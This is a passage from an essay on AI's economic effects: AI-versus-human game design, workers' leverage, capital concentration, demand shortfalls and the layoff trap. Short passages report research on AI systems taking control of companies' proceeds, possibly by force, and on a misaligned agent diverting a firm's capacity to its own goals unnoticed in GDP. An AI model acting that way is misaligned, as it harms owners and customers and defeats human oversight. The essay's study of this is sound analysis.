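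They also note that people still spend money on horses and sailboats, even though engines replaced them. Anton Korinek has suggested that demand for human workers may last in childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and oversight of AI. Restrepo is more doubtful, asking whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI system could match the best therapists in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. A patient might, but in his model the therapist could never earn more than the cost of running an AI system good enough to change the patient's mind.

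In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested two versions of this hope in a market for simple computer games. One is that people are better than AI at judging what other people will enjoy, and the other is that customers value human involvement for its own sake.

In the first of three studies, 296 people each designed three games. They started from plain versions of familiar games, such as one resembling Tetris, and sent three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent, testing the game between rounds. For the AI-designed games, a language model wrote a single instruction to the same coding agent and never tested the result. Customers then named the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play the new game instead of the plain one for at least a minute. As in the experiment on TikTok and Instagram, a randomly drawn price gave them a reason to answer honestly. Later, 180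 creative professionals designed games, and 549 new customers judged a mix of games by amateurs, professionals and AI.

Customers in the first study were willing to pay 47 cents on average for the AI's games and 37 cents for those that people designed. The professionals' games also did worse than the AI's, by 0.16 standard deviations, and customers rated the AI's games as more creative and more fun. On average, amateur designers had expected to beat the AI by 9 cents and professionals by 17, but these predictions reversed after they read the AI's idea for a game.

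Telling customers whether a person or an AI had designed a game made no clear difference to the AI's lead. Across the studies, that lead was 6.8 cents when customers didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did. Customers who didn't know couldn't tell the AI's games from people's. They gave the AI's games a 59% chance of being designed by a person, and the human-designed games 58%. It didn't help the human designer when customers were told that their money would go to that person.

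These results are fairly bad news for commercial design and other creative jobs in which customers never meet the maker. People had several advantages in the experiment, including the chance to test and improve their games, and they still lost. But an AI agent wrote all the code, so the people contributed ideas rather than craftsmanship, and someone who pays extra for a hand-knitted jumper may not care who thought up a one-minute game. Earlier research did find that customers valued things more when they knew a person had made them. Conlon and Schwardmann are unsure whether their findings extend to star musicians and authors, or to sellers whom customers know personally.

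The experiment provides even less evidence about services in which a person is part of what the customer buys. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and people still watch humans play. Parents may likewise prefer to have people look after their children. This demand could keep many people in work, but only if their customers have money to spend, which depends on who receives the income from machines.

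The designers also enjoyed the work. Four in five were at least moderately proud of their game, and before starting, they would have given up an average of 41 cents rather than skip a task. Some of that amount reflects the payment they expected, but they also wanted to keep and share what they had made. If AI took over the job, GDP would include the better games but not the designers' lost enjoyment.

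### What workers could still refuse

Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in an economy run by AI, "we would not be missed". The earlier formula shows how this could happen. With one machine per worker and σ = 2, a walkout by half the workforce cuts output by 35%. With 100 machines per worker, it cuts output by only 10%, or by 1% if machines are perfect substitutes. At σ = 2, the workers earn four times what they used to, so they can become much richer while losing most of their power to disrupt production. The walkout becomes more damaging as machines are added only at σ = 0.5, where it cuts output by half.

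When a small percentage of workers walk out, output falls by roughly that percentage times labour's share of income. The labour share therefore measures workers' collective power to disrupt production as well as their spending power. It is only a rough guide, because a firm can't rearrange its machines overnight, and a few people in a power station's control room can stop far more production than you would expect from their wages.

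The threat to quit also depends on being able to find another job. Between 2001 and 2019, according to Korinek and colleagues, a 10% fall in the rate at which unemployed Americans found work went with a fall of about 5% in the rate at which people quit. In the extreme scenario, where 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed, an office worker who objected to what her firm was doing would be much more reluctant to resign. Electricians would be in a stronger position than today, at least until robots could do their work.

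Workers also influence production through small judgements that no manager asked them to make. The machinist who notices bad leather acts on her own view of what customers should have to accept. An AI system might notice the leather too, and developers already train models to refuse some requests. But the developer would largely decide what the system objected to, and copies of one model would tend to object to the same things. A factory with 500 machinists is more likely than one run by copies of a single model to have someone who objects to a problem nobody anticipated.

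In Restrepo's model, computers take over the jobs that give workers the most leverage. These jobs are bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, and his examples include decision making, national security, energy and logistics. People might keep their jobs in crafts and hospitality, but by his definition the economy could keep growing without more of their work, so a strike by potters and hotel staff would have little effect on what everyone else produced.

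## How ownership of machines decides what is produced

If machines did most of the work, most income would go to the people who owned them, and factories would mostly make what those people wanted to buy. What an economy produced would then depend on how many owners there were, how much of their income they spent, and what they spent it on.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that ownership would become more and more concentrated. Philip Trammell is an economist at Stanford, and Dwarkesh Patel is a podcaster. They build on Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality keeps growing until a shock such as a war interrupts it, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right once AI can do all the work. Their argument has four main premises:

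- Machines can fully replace human labour.
- The return on capital stays high as capital accumulates.
- The rich save more of their income and earn more on their savings.
- Many of the fastest-growing firms stay private, so small investors can't buy into them.

They conclude that unless governments redistribute heavily, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or to their heirs, and especially to those who saved the most.

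### Would machines keep earning?

In the past, accumulating capital has limited its own effect on inequality, because extra machines earn little without more people to run them. Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. Each owner gains by digging another well, but if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that most of the benefit goes to the people who drink it. A review they cite, covering 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, found that machines have not been close substitutes for American workers.

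This limit would not apply to machines that needed nobody to operate them. Trammell and Patel define full automation as the point at which machines can make everything people value, or something similar enough that customers don't switch to the human-made version as the machine-made one becomes plentiful. Under this definition, people could still have jobs, even well-paid ones.

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that owners' share of income would rise if machines could easily replace workers, but he doubts it would reach 100%. Investors build another machine only if it will earn enough to reward them for waiting and to cover the value it loses. If savers want 3% a year and AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year, mostly because better hardware comes out, the next machine has to earn 33% a year. The rapid progress that lets machines replace people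 also makes last year's machines obsolete. For owners' share to approach 100%, new machines would have to keep earning that much no matter how many already existed. Otherwise investors would stop adding to the stock of machines, perhaps when owners were receiving 70% or 80% of income.

A return of 33% is very high by today's standards, but a robot that could build an equally good robot every year would earn about 100%. Albrecht's objection therefore depends on how fast machines could build copies of themselves. Even if he is right, an economy in which owners receive 80% of income would produce mostly for owners. One simulated case in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) fits his account better than it fits Trammell and Patel's. In that case, AI raises productivity and households save more, but the return on investment falls as capital accumulates.

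Albrecht also argues that workers would end up paying a tax on capital. If savers insist on 4% after tax and the government takes a fifth of their return, a machine has to earn 5% before anyone will build it. Investors stop building machines that earn less than that, so workers have less equipment and their wages fall. This argument holds as long as machines make workers more productive. If machines were perfect substitutes for people, fewer machines would reduce output but leave wages unchanged.

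### How patient owners pull ahead

A fortune that grows by 5% a year is about 11.5 times as large after 50 years, and one that grows by 8% is about 47 times as large. If the two started out equal, the second would be about four times as large as the first after 50 years, and almost 17 times as large after a century.

Owners can create such a gap just by spending different amounts. Suppose two sisters each inherit £1 million worth of machines that earn 9% a year. The elder spends 4% of her fortune each year and the younger spends 1%, and both invest the rest of their income in more machines.

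| | At the start | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Elder sister's fortune | £1 million | £11.5 million |
| Younger sister's fortune | £1 million | £46.9 million |
| Elder sister's yearly spending on herself | £40,000 | £459,000 |
| Younger sister's yearly spending on herself | £10,000 | £469,000 |
| Share of their joint income that buys consumer goods | 28% | 18% |

Both sisters live far better than they did, and neither has changed her habits. But the younger sister now has four fifths of the income and spends most of it on machines, so machine makers get 82% of the sisters' money instead of 72%. As her fortune outgrows her sister's, the share spent on consumer goods will fall towards 11%. An economy of such owners would gradually shift from making things people use to making equipment, because the people who most like using things would own a shrinking share of the economy.

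Heirs who squander a fortune today can go back to work and save again. Trammell and Patel argue that without wages to save from, a family that spent its capital would almost never recover. They therefore expect owners to rely more on trusts that stop descendants from spending the money quickly. They also expect charitable foundations that spend slowly to receive a growing share of income. American foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets each year, but that would hardly slow their growth if returns were several times higher. Factories might then be filling orders based on instructions written a century earlier.

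Investors' attitudes to risk also affect how much they end up owning. Suppose that each year a venture is equally likely to double the money invested in it or lose 60% of it. After one good year and one bad year, someone who invests everything has 80% of what she started with, while someone who invests a third of her money each year has 107%. The Kelly rule is to invest the share that gives the fastest long-run growth, which here is a third. Trammell and Patel note that if everyone saved at the same rate and could make the same investments, people who roughly followed the Kelly rule would almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

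Ownership could become concentrated even if returns fell as Albrecht expects. Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that the most patient households would end up with all the capital, and Robert Becker proved it for a simple model in 1980. Suppose one family keeps saving as long as it earns at least 3%, and another does so only if it earns at least 5%. When the return drops below 5%, the second family starts selling its machines, while the first keeps buying until the return reaches 3%.

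The same thing would happen between equally patient families if one were worse at holding on to capital. A family that loses two percentage points a year to fees, poor advice and forced sales in emergencies needs a 5% return to earn 3%, so it too would sell while the other family was still buying. Albrecht's limit on accumulation would leave workers with a share of income, but it wouldn't spread ownership more widely. Becker's model doesn't allow for patient parents having impatient children, or for careful families losing a fortune through bad luck.

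### Will owners pay for human work?

Owners might spend much of their money on services from other people. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson notes that the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81% in 1810 to 1% two centuries later, while people found new and better-paid work that nobody had imagined. He expects people to keep wanting human company, as well as art and entertainment because humans made them. He argues that if we assume people will still envy each other amid plenty, we should also assume they will still want each other.

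The history of farming is weak evidence here, because machines couldn't do the jobs that replaced farm work. The desire for human contact is a better reason for hope, and if it is strong enough, full automation in Trammell and Patel's sense won't happen. But that desire creates jobs only when owners spend money on themselves. If a third of the two sisters' consumption spending went to other people's work, those workers would receive about 9% of the sisters' income at the start and 6% after 50 years, though their total pay would still rise more than 18-fold over that time.

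### Investments that small savers can't make

The sisters earned the same return, but in practice large investors often earn more. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments got better returns than smaller ones, and he credited better managers and a wider choice of investments. If a rich family earned 8% and spent 1% of its fortune each year, while a poorer one earned 5% and spent 4%, the ratio of their fortunes would grow about 18-fold in 50 years.

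Trammell and Patel expect private firms to widen this gap. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% when they wrote. One likely reason is that firms increasingly depend on technology and ideas that outsiders find hard to value. A large investor can afford to investigate such a firm, but a small saver buying shares on the stock market can't, and publishing the details might help competitors. Trammell and Patel add that if a few people owned almost all wealth, firms would have little reason to go public to raise money from everyone else.

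Trammell and Patel's example of a firm closed to ordinary savers was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Six months later, The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026) reported that SpaceX, which it called Musk's rocket and AI company, had begun trading on the stock market. Ordinary savers can therefore sometimes invest in such firms later. But Musk became the world's first trillionaire when trading began, which suggests that much of the growth came before the public could buy in. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI might narrow the gap by making private firms easier to value or by pooling small savings, but they doubt AI would close it.

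They also expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones. A poor country can now grow quickly by importing equipment that makes its workers more productive. If workers no longer mattered to production, each country's income would depend mainly on the capital it already had, and producers around the world would have little reason to make things for people in countries without much capital.

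### Who owns and who spends today

American wealth is already very concentrated. The top 1% of households hold 32.5% of household wealth, the highest share since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989, while the bottom half hold 2.3% (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). The average household in the top 1% is therefore about 700 times as rich as the average household in the bottom half. The top 0.1% had $25.1 trillion in early 2026 (St. Louis Fed, FRED, 2026, *Net Worth Held by the Top 0.1%*).

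These figures don't show that patient saving has concentrated wealth recently. According to Bloomberg's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026), wealth inequality levelled off in the late 2010s and early 2020s, then rose mainly because of three years of stock market gains. By the end of 2025, stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). A stock market crash could reverse part of the rise in inequality.

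Stock ownership is even more concentrated than wealth as a whole. Trammell and Patel report that in 2023 the richest 1% of Americans owned 54% of publicly traded stock, the next 9% owned 39%, and the bottom half owned 1%. FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) also puts the bottom half's share at about 1%, but its source, the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts*, combines public and private corporations, so the figure doesn't separate out how much private firms add to the gap. Poorer Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and ordinary houses can't be used to make robots.

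If all income came from shares and nobody's holdings changed, half the population would receive about 1% of it. American incomes before redistribution now score 0.42 on the Gini scale of inequality. They would score about 0.75 if all income came from wealth and every kind of wealth earned the same return, and over 0.9 if it all came from shares. The highest recorded score for any country's incomes is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

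Economists disagree much more about spending than about wealth. A widely reported figure from Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics, which appeared in Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025), is that the top tenth of earners do 49.2% of consumer spending. The Dallas Fed contrasts it with data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which put their share at about 20% and show no rise since 2004. Advisor Perspectives (2026) gives figures for the top fifth in the 2020s, including one from two Dallas Fed researchers who used Zandi's method with an adjustment for taxes:

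| Share of consumer spending | Top 10% of earners | Top 20% of earners |
|---|---|---|
| BLS | about 20% | 38.3% |
| Moody's Analytics | 49.2% | 57.2% |
| Dallas Fed researchers | – | 56.5% |

According to the Minneapolis Fed, Moody's estimates how much each group saved from changes in its wealth and counts the rest of its income as spending, so any mistake about savings becomes a mistake about spending. The consultancy Beacon Economics calls a related claim, that the top fifth do nearly 60% of spending, "almost certainly wrong". The Dallas researchers got a similar result to Moody's, but they used the same method, so it isn't independent support. Surveys, however, tend to miss the very rich. The true figure may well lie between the survey estimates and those of Moody's, and nobody can yet say with confidence how far American production already caters to the richest tenth.

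### Falling behind and being outbid

People can lose influence over production without becoming poorer if output grows fast enough. Thompson asks whether it matters who owns the robots if everyone's material wants are met, and he thinks much of the worry is about how much people have compared with others. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that what people can consume matters more than their relative wealth. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth while other people owned galaxies, but he worries that the very rich would use their wealth to gain political power.

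Machines can increase the supply of boots but not of land. Suppose a valley has 100 acres, and everybody spends a tenth of their income on land. Workers earn 60 and owners earn 40, so workers have 60 acres. Then automation raises owners' income to 1,140, workers still earn 60, and manufactured goods become 90% cheaper. Workers can now buy ten times as many boots, but owners bid up the price of land twelvefold, which leaves workers with five acres.

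Whether the workers are better off depends on what they need the land for. If they used it for large gardens, they might be happy with the exchange. If they needed 20 acres to grow their food, they would go hungry even with plenty of cheap boots, unless machines could produce food with much less land. Energy could become scarce for them in the same way if robot factories and data centres needed more than power companies could supply.

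This danger may be distant. Trammell and Patel note that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They expect natural resources' share of income to stay low for a long time but eventually to approach 100% if robot factories and solar panels fill the world. People who lived on wages would then have to outbid factory owners for land to live on. Those who had bought land early would do very well, but the poorer half of Americans own little land besides the plots under their homes.

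Mowshowitz points out that people who can't sell their labour and own no capital will starve however low prices fall, unless somebody gives them money. He adds that a very small tax could support everyone in such a rich economy, provided people could still collect it.

### Would the owners stay human?

Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything but still obeys people and the property laws of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of such AI. If abundance came instead, he thinks their ideas about property would change considerably. Shares give their owner an income only while courts, police and managers honour them, and in this scenario machines might do all three jobs.

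Mowshowitz says Trammell and Patel's conclusion obviously follows if we grant several unstated assumptions: people survive and keep owning most capital, they invest sensibly even though AI systems far outmatch them, and everyone respects property claims of any size. He makes the same complaint about the economists who replied to them, including Albrecht. These economists apply standard models to a world in which he thinks the models' basic assumptions would fail.

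He especially doubts that AI systems would own nothing. He argues that if the law let them hold property, they would end up with all the capital, because AI systems that somebody had told to seek the best returns would earn them. They might also spend less than any human owner. An AI system that started with £1 million of machines earning 9% a year and bought only more machines would have £74 million after 50 years, compared with the younger sister's £47 million.

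## Whether an economy can grow without human customers

An owner who spends her whole income on machines creates as much work for machine makers as she would for bootmakers if she spent it on boots. Whether an economy could keep growing on such purchases depends on why people buy machines.

### Why investment needs a customer

Final demand is spending on goods that are not used up in making other goods. It consists of household consumption, investment in things like machines and buildings, government purchases, and exports minus imports. The £90 the woman pays for her boots counts as final demand. The factory's spending on leather doesn't, because the price of the boots already includes it. A new sewing machine does count, since the factory will still have it next year.

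Statisticians treat the boots and the sewing machine alike, but the woman buys the boots to wear, while the factory's owner buys the machine only for the money it will bring in. If the machine costs £5,000 and lasts five years, the owner has to expect it to bring in at least £1,000 a year plus interest, after paying for leather and labour. The firm that makes sewing machines does the same sum before it buys a lathe, so it too relies on somebody wanting boots.

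Investment can also fall much faster than the sales it depends on. Suppose the boot factory needs 100 machines and ten wear out every year. With steady sales, it orders ten. If sales rise by 5%, it needs 105 machines and orders 15. If sales fall by 10%, it needs only the 90 that still work and orders none.

Investors can build for years before they have customers if they expect customers to come. Investors in Britain's railways did this in the 1840s, and many lost their money when traffic was lower than expected.

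### Who else could do the buying

Some people want to be richer even when they have no plans for the money. If such people held most of the wealth, machines might be worth building just to add to their fortunes, especially if the machines could build one another. But if nobody will ever use the machines to make consumer goods, their owners can sell them only to other people who like owning machines, so the machines' value would depend on people continuing to like owning them.

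Governments can also replace household customers. In the Second World War, the American government bought more than two fifths of the country's output, factories that had made family cars switched to tanks and aircraft, and the economy grew quickly. A government that taxed or owned the machines could do the same in peacetime with a space programme or an arms race. Whether people wanted the result would depend on how much say they had in the government's plans, since they would no longer influence production through what they bought.

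The least familiar possibility is that AI systems do the buying. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers what happens if control over the proceeds of AI passes from human-owned companies to the AI. Managers might hand over control voluntarily, because a company that let its AI decide would win market share, or the AI might take it by force. The paper predicts that the human share of the total economy would shrink gradually towards zero as the AI economy outgrows it.

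Market prices might slow this down. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes an AI agent that divides its productive capacity between the business it runs and its own purposes. The agent diverts less capacity from the business when each unit earns more there. So if many agents divert capacity and goods become scarce, prices rise and the higher earnings draw some of that capacity back into production. This depends on customers who can pay the higher prices, and such customers might be hard to find if people had lost most of their income.

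If an AI system in charge of a company bought chips to pursue its own goals, statisticians would probably record the purchase as investment, and measured output would rise. Economists would not be able to tell from GDP alone that production had shifted away from serving human customers.

### The layoff trap

A more immediate worry is that companies could destroy their own customer base by using AI to replace the workers who buy from them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which every firm foresees this and replaces its workers anyway.

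Suppose ten firms make everything in an industry. A worker costs £20 an hour and an AI system that does the same task costs £16, so automating the task saves a firm £4 an hour. The worker makes up half her lost pay through another job or benefits, which leaves her £10 an hour short. She spends half her income on the industry's goods, so the industry loses £5 in sales. All ten firms sell at the same price and share the loss equally, so each loses 50p. The firm that automated is £3.50 better off, while its nine rivals lose £4.50 between them.

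If all ten firms automate one task each, every firm saves £4 but loses £5 from the layoffs, 50p for each firm that automates. Each ends up £1 worse off than if nobody had automated. But a firm that held out while the other nine automated would lose £4.50 and save nothing. Every firm therefore does better by automating, whatever the others do, and a promise to hold back would not change that.

In general, if automating a task saves the firm *s*, costs the industry *ℓ* in sales, and there are *N* firms, a firm gains by automating whenever

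s > ℓ/N.

Here that means any industry with at least two firms. A monopolist would bear the whole £5 loss, so it would keep its workers. Competition spreads the damage over more rivals, so the usual presumption that it makes firms serve the public better fails in this model.

The most extreme form of the trap, in which every firm loses, occurs only if AI is just slightly cheaper than people. If the AI system cost £6 instead of £16, each firm would save £14 and lose £5, so the industry would profit from automating everything.

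A milder form can still occur if some tasks are hard to hand over to AI. Suppose the cost of integrating AI rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to £20 for the hardest. Firms acting together would automate tasks until the integration cost reached £9 (£14 minus £5), which covers 45% of tasks. Firms acting alone subtract only 50p, so they continue until the cost reaches £13.50 and automate 67.5%. They still make more profit than before AI, but the gain is a quarter smaller than if they had acted together. With Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative figures and many competing firms, the industry automates twice as much as would maximise its profits.

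They also found that falling wages don't solve the problem. Cheaper workers reduce the saving from automation, so it takes more competitors to create the trap, but each firm still ignores most of the sales that other firms lose when it automates. Better AI can make the problem worse. If a machine makes more boots per hour than a machinist, each firm also automates to take customers from its rivals, but no firm gains customers when they all do it.

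The model doesn't show an economy running out of customers, though. In its basic version, firms make the same quantity of goods whether people or machines do the work, and the price falls until everything sells. Laid-off workers can buy less, but people who have kept their incomes can buy more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe overautomation as a loss to both workers and owners, but they count only wages and profits. They acknowledge that when AI raises output, this measure understates what people gain from lower prices.

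They cite the payments company Block as a sign that firms are heading this way. Block cut nearly half its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. We would see this if firms were in the trap, but also if automation were simply a good idea.

### Where the saved wages go

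When the machinist loses her £20 an hour, £16 goes to the company that supplies the AI and £4 to her former employer. The supplier pays for chips, electricity and engineers, and its shareholders keep the rest. Every pound is still somebody's income. If the recipients spent it all, total demand would be the same as before, although the money might go to yacht builders instead of boot factories.

In *On that AI "doom loop"* (2026), Neil Shearing, chief economist at the consultancy Capital Economics, objected to an essay by the research firm Citrini that had alarmed investors with a story of AI wiping out whole industries. He pointed out that when AI replaces travel agents, the agents lose revenue, but their former customers save the same money and can spend it elsewhere. He still saw a plausible risk that a few technology companies would collect most of the gains and save them, which could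 reduce demand and raise unemployment. Governments could respond by taxing the excess profits and spending the money, and he thought the pandemic had shown that they would act on that scale if they had to.

The basic layoff model assumes that owners spend nothing in the industry, so it leaves out this recycling of income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that letting owners spend some of their gains there narrows the gap between what firms do and what would maximise their joint profits, but say the gap doesn't close under realistic assumptions.

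How much owners would spend is uncertain. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* calculates that each extra dollar of share value created by AI profits leads to about 1.6 cents of consumption. A dollar of share value is a claim on many years of profit, so it makes more sense to compare the 1.6 cents with one year's earnings than with the whole dollar. If shares earn 5% a year, the owner is spending about a third of that year's 5 cents.

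Money that owners don't spend can still add to demand. They can lend it or buy shares with it, and companies can use it to build machines. Demand falls only if companies can't find enough machines worth building, which depends on who will buy what the machines make.

### An island with too few hungry people

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas works through an extreme case with a parable from his colleague Tom Cunningham. An island has 100 workers and ten owners, who live on fish and coconuts. First somebody invents nets that fish by themselves, and the workers move to the coconut groves. Fish becomes cheap, so the workers may be better off. Then a machine takes over the coconuts as well, and the workers have no income. Each owner wants ten fish and ten coconuts a day, or 200 items in all. The machines could produce 10,000, but the owners don't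 want the other 9,800 and the workers can't afford them.

Imas turns this into numbers. Before AI, workers receive 60% of income and spend 90p of each extra pound, while owners spend 20p. People also spend a basic 38 whatever their income. Out of an average extra pound, the island spends 0.6 × 90p + 0.4 × 20p = 62p, and output settles where it equals total spending:

output = 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100.

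AI then cuts the workers' share to 5% and lowers prices by 30%. Cheaper goods raise basic spending only to 40, because people soon have enough of everything. The island now spends an average of 23.5p of each extra pound, so output falls to 40/0.765, or about 52. The economy has shrunk by nearly half, even though it could make far more than before.

The result depends heavily on how quickly people stop wanting to buy more. For output to stay at 100, basic spending would have to double to about 76. The calculation also assumes that savings never pay for investment. In a second version that includes investment, keeping output at 100 would require more than half of output to go into new machines, compared with 15% before. Interest rates would normally fall until companies wanted to invest that much. If rates can't fall far enough, output drops to about 37 and the stock of machines shrinks too.

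Imas thinks such a collapse is unlikely. He expects automation to be gradual and incomplete, and he doubts the rich would run out of things to buy, since earlier generations never imagined wanting air conditioning or video games. Savings could pay for businesses that invent new products. He also thinks governments would step in before output fell. He concludes that weak demand could hold growth below the more optimistic forecasts but probably wouldn't make it negative.

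Those are good reasons to doubt that GDP would fall, but some of them would not help the workers. If the owners came to want space travel, the island's output could soar while the workers still had no money for fish. The workers might go back to fishing for one another with the old nets, much as people in Restrepo's zone without AI could support themselves, but only if the owners let them use the beach.

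### When people save too little

An economy can also shrink because people spend too much of their income. In *Robots Are Us* (2015), Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs modelled an economy in which people work and save when young and live off their savings when old. Young people's savings pay for the economy's machines. Some people write software that helps produce goods (labelled "corn" in the model), while others provide services that only a person can perform (labelled "prayers").

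Software then starts to last longer. Coding pays better at first, because each program is useful for longer, so wages and savings rise. But as old code accumulates, demand for people to write new code falls. Once a chess program can beat everyone, for example, few programmers are needed to improve it. Coders move into services and push down wages there. The young then earn and save less, which leaves the next generation with better software but fewer machines.

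Imas describes a simulation in which the share of code that survives from one period to the next rises from zero to 70%. National income first rises by 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below where it started. In the long run, the stock of machines falls by 65% and wages fall by 25%. Each period lasts 30 to 40 years, so people alive during the boom benefit and later generations bear the losses. In another run, where people save 85% instead of 20%, progress leaves everyone permanently better off.

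The patient owners described in the last section would prevent this decline, because they would keep paying for machines however little the young earned. But they would also make Imas's collapse more likely, because they spend so little on themselves. To decide which problem to worry about, we would need to know who receives the income from AI and how much they save.

### A brake on automation

Weak demand might slow automation well before it caused a collapse, because developers who expect fewer paying customers have less reason to invent better AI. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes how large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes into investment. The consumer market would shrink, which could reduce the returns that fund AI innovation.

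How strong this brake is would depend on how fast the economy grew. Suppose output is 100, of which consumers buy 70. If automation doubles output but consumers' share drops to 30%, they buy 60, and a developer who sells to them has a smaller market. If output triples and consumers have the same 30% share, they buy 90, and the market has grown. A developer could also sell to the companies doing the investing. That would weaken the brake, but the AI would then be designed around what those companies wanted.

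Economists raised the issue before the current boom. In *Artificial Intelligence, Jobs, Inequality and Productivity*, Gries and Naudé (2018) added limits on demand to a standard model of growth through new products. Such models usually leave these limits out. Most of the results that Trammell and Korinek reviewed come from models that assume whatever an economy can produce finds a buyer. In those models, full automation speeds up growth even as labour's share of income falls.

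Which approach fits better probably depends on the time span. Over a few years, prices and interest rates may not adjust enough to keep factories busy, as in any recession. Over decades, both have more time to adjust, and owners have more time to find new things to want. The collapse Imas describes therefore seems more plausible as a severe slump than as a permanent state.

### Who is buying now

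The American economy is still far from running without human customers. Household consumption accounts for roughly two thirds of output, and private investment in buildings, equipment and software for about 18%. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up capital spending by the five companies that build most AI infrastructure: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

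| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending ($ billions) | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Relative to US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Relative to US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |

The percentages are approximate, because the companies' totals include data centres abroad, as well as Amazon's warehouses and other spending unrelated to AI. No company has issued formal guidance for 2027. Even so, AI investment is on course in 2026 to easily pass the late-1990s peak in telecoms investment, which was about 1.5% of GDP.

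Wachter and Wachter report that AI spending accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in American GDP in the year to the end of 2025, and that companies' investment in equipment would have fallen without it. In the first quarter of 2026, investment in data centres grew at an annual rate of more than 22%, according to *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*.

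Jessica and Jonathan Wachter treat this spending as a kind of revealed preference. A company that maximises its value adds data centres until the next one would no longer pay for itself. If companies suddenly want many more data centres while investors demand the same return, the companies must expect each one to earn more. In the Wachters' model, the planned spending makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises to about 2.7 times its previous level. That rise alone would add 5 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030. If more booms of the same size followed, the total could reach 58 points according to the paper's abstract, or about 40 according to its introduction.

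Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* considers the 5-point scenario the most useful for decisions, because the higher ones depend on speculative further booms. It adds that even the 5-point scenario relies on strong assumptions about, for instance, market power and how quickly companies can expand.

The calculation also reflects only what executives expect. They might be overoptimistic, or afraid to let a rival get ahead, and the Wachters warn that these firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin, expect companies to fund more of the spending with debt, and say that the boom can last only if AI companies meet high expectations for their earnings. Lenders want to be repaid in money, which has to come from customers, so the boom still depends on final demand even though much of the money is going to machines.

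### Can growth mean anything without people?

In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, December 2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle argues that how much AI can produce is the wrong question. She says most studies of AI and growth, such as Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, look at supply, and few ask what the extra output will be for. In her view, economic value comes from meeting people's needs, and future growth will depend on finding problems that people still want solved.

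She adds that the most important technologies end up as a small part of the economy because they become so cheap. In the middle of the 19th century, people had to work about three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late 20th century, they had to work less than half a second. Everything now depends on electricity and print, yet electricity generation is about 2% of British GDP and printing 0.5%. Coyle expects AI to become a small part of the economy too, while value shifts towards human relationships, trust and perhaps handmade goods.

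This seems to conflict with the Wachters' scenarios, in which AI makes up between 8% and 39% of the economy by 2030. Both could be right, because a technology can take up a lot of the economy while companies are building it and much less once it is cheap. But her history has the same weakness as Thompson's history of farming, because the people those machines displaced could find other paid work. If most people had no wages, the tastes of owners would determine whether the money saved by cheap AI went to human relationships.

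Coyle calls economic value "a moral metric, not a technical one". That seems the right standard for judging an economy, and by that standard machines building machines for nobody's benefit would not count as growth. But GDP includes a data centre at the price somebody paid for it, so an economy could stop meeting people's needs without any fall in the figures that governments watch.

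## How self-copying machines could crowd out consumption

In every case so far, whoever bought a machine had a use for it, even if only to get richer or to serve an AI system's own plans. Machines could also displace consumer goods without anyone intending it, if the software inside them affected how many more machines got built. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes a competitive economy in which this happens even though every firm seeks profit and people can unplug any machine they choose.

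### Machines that make machines

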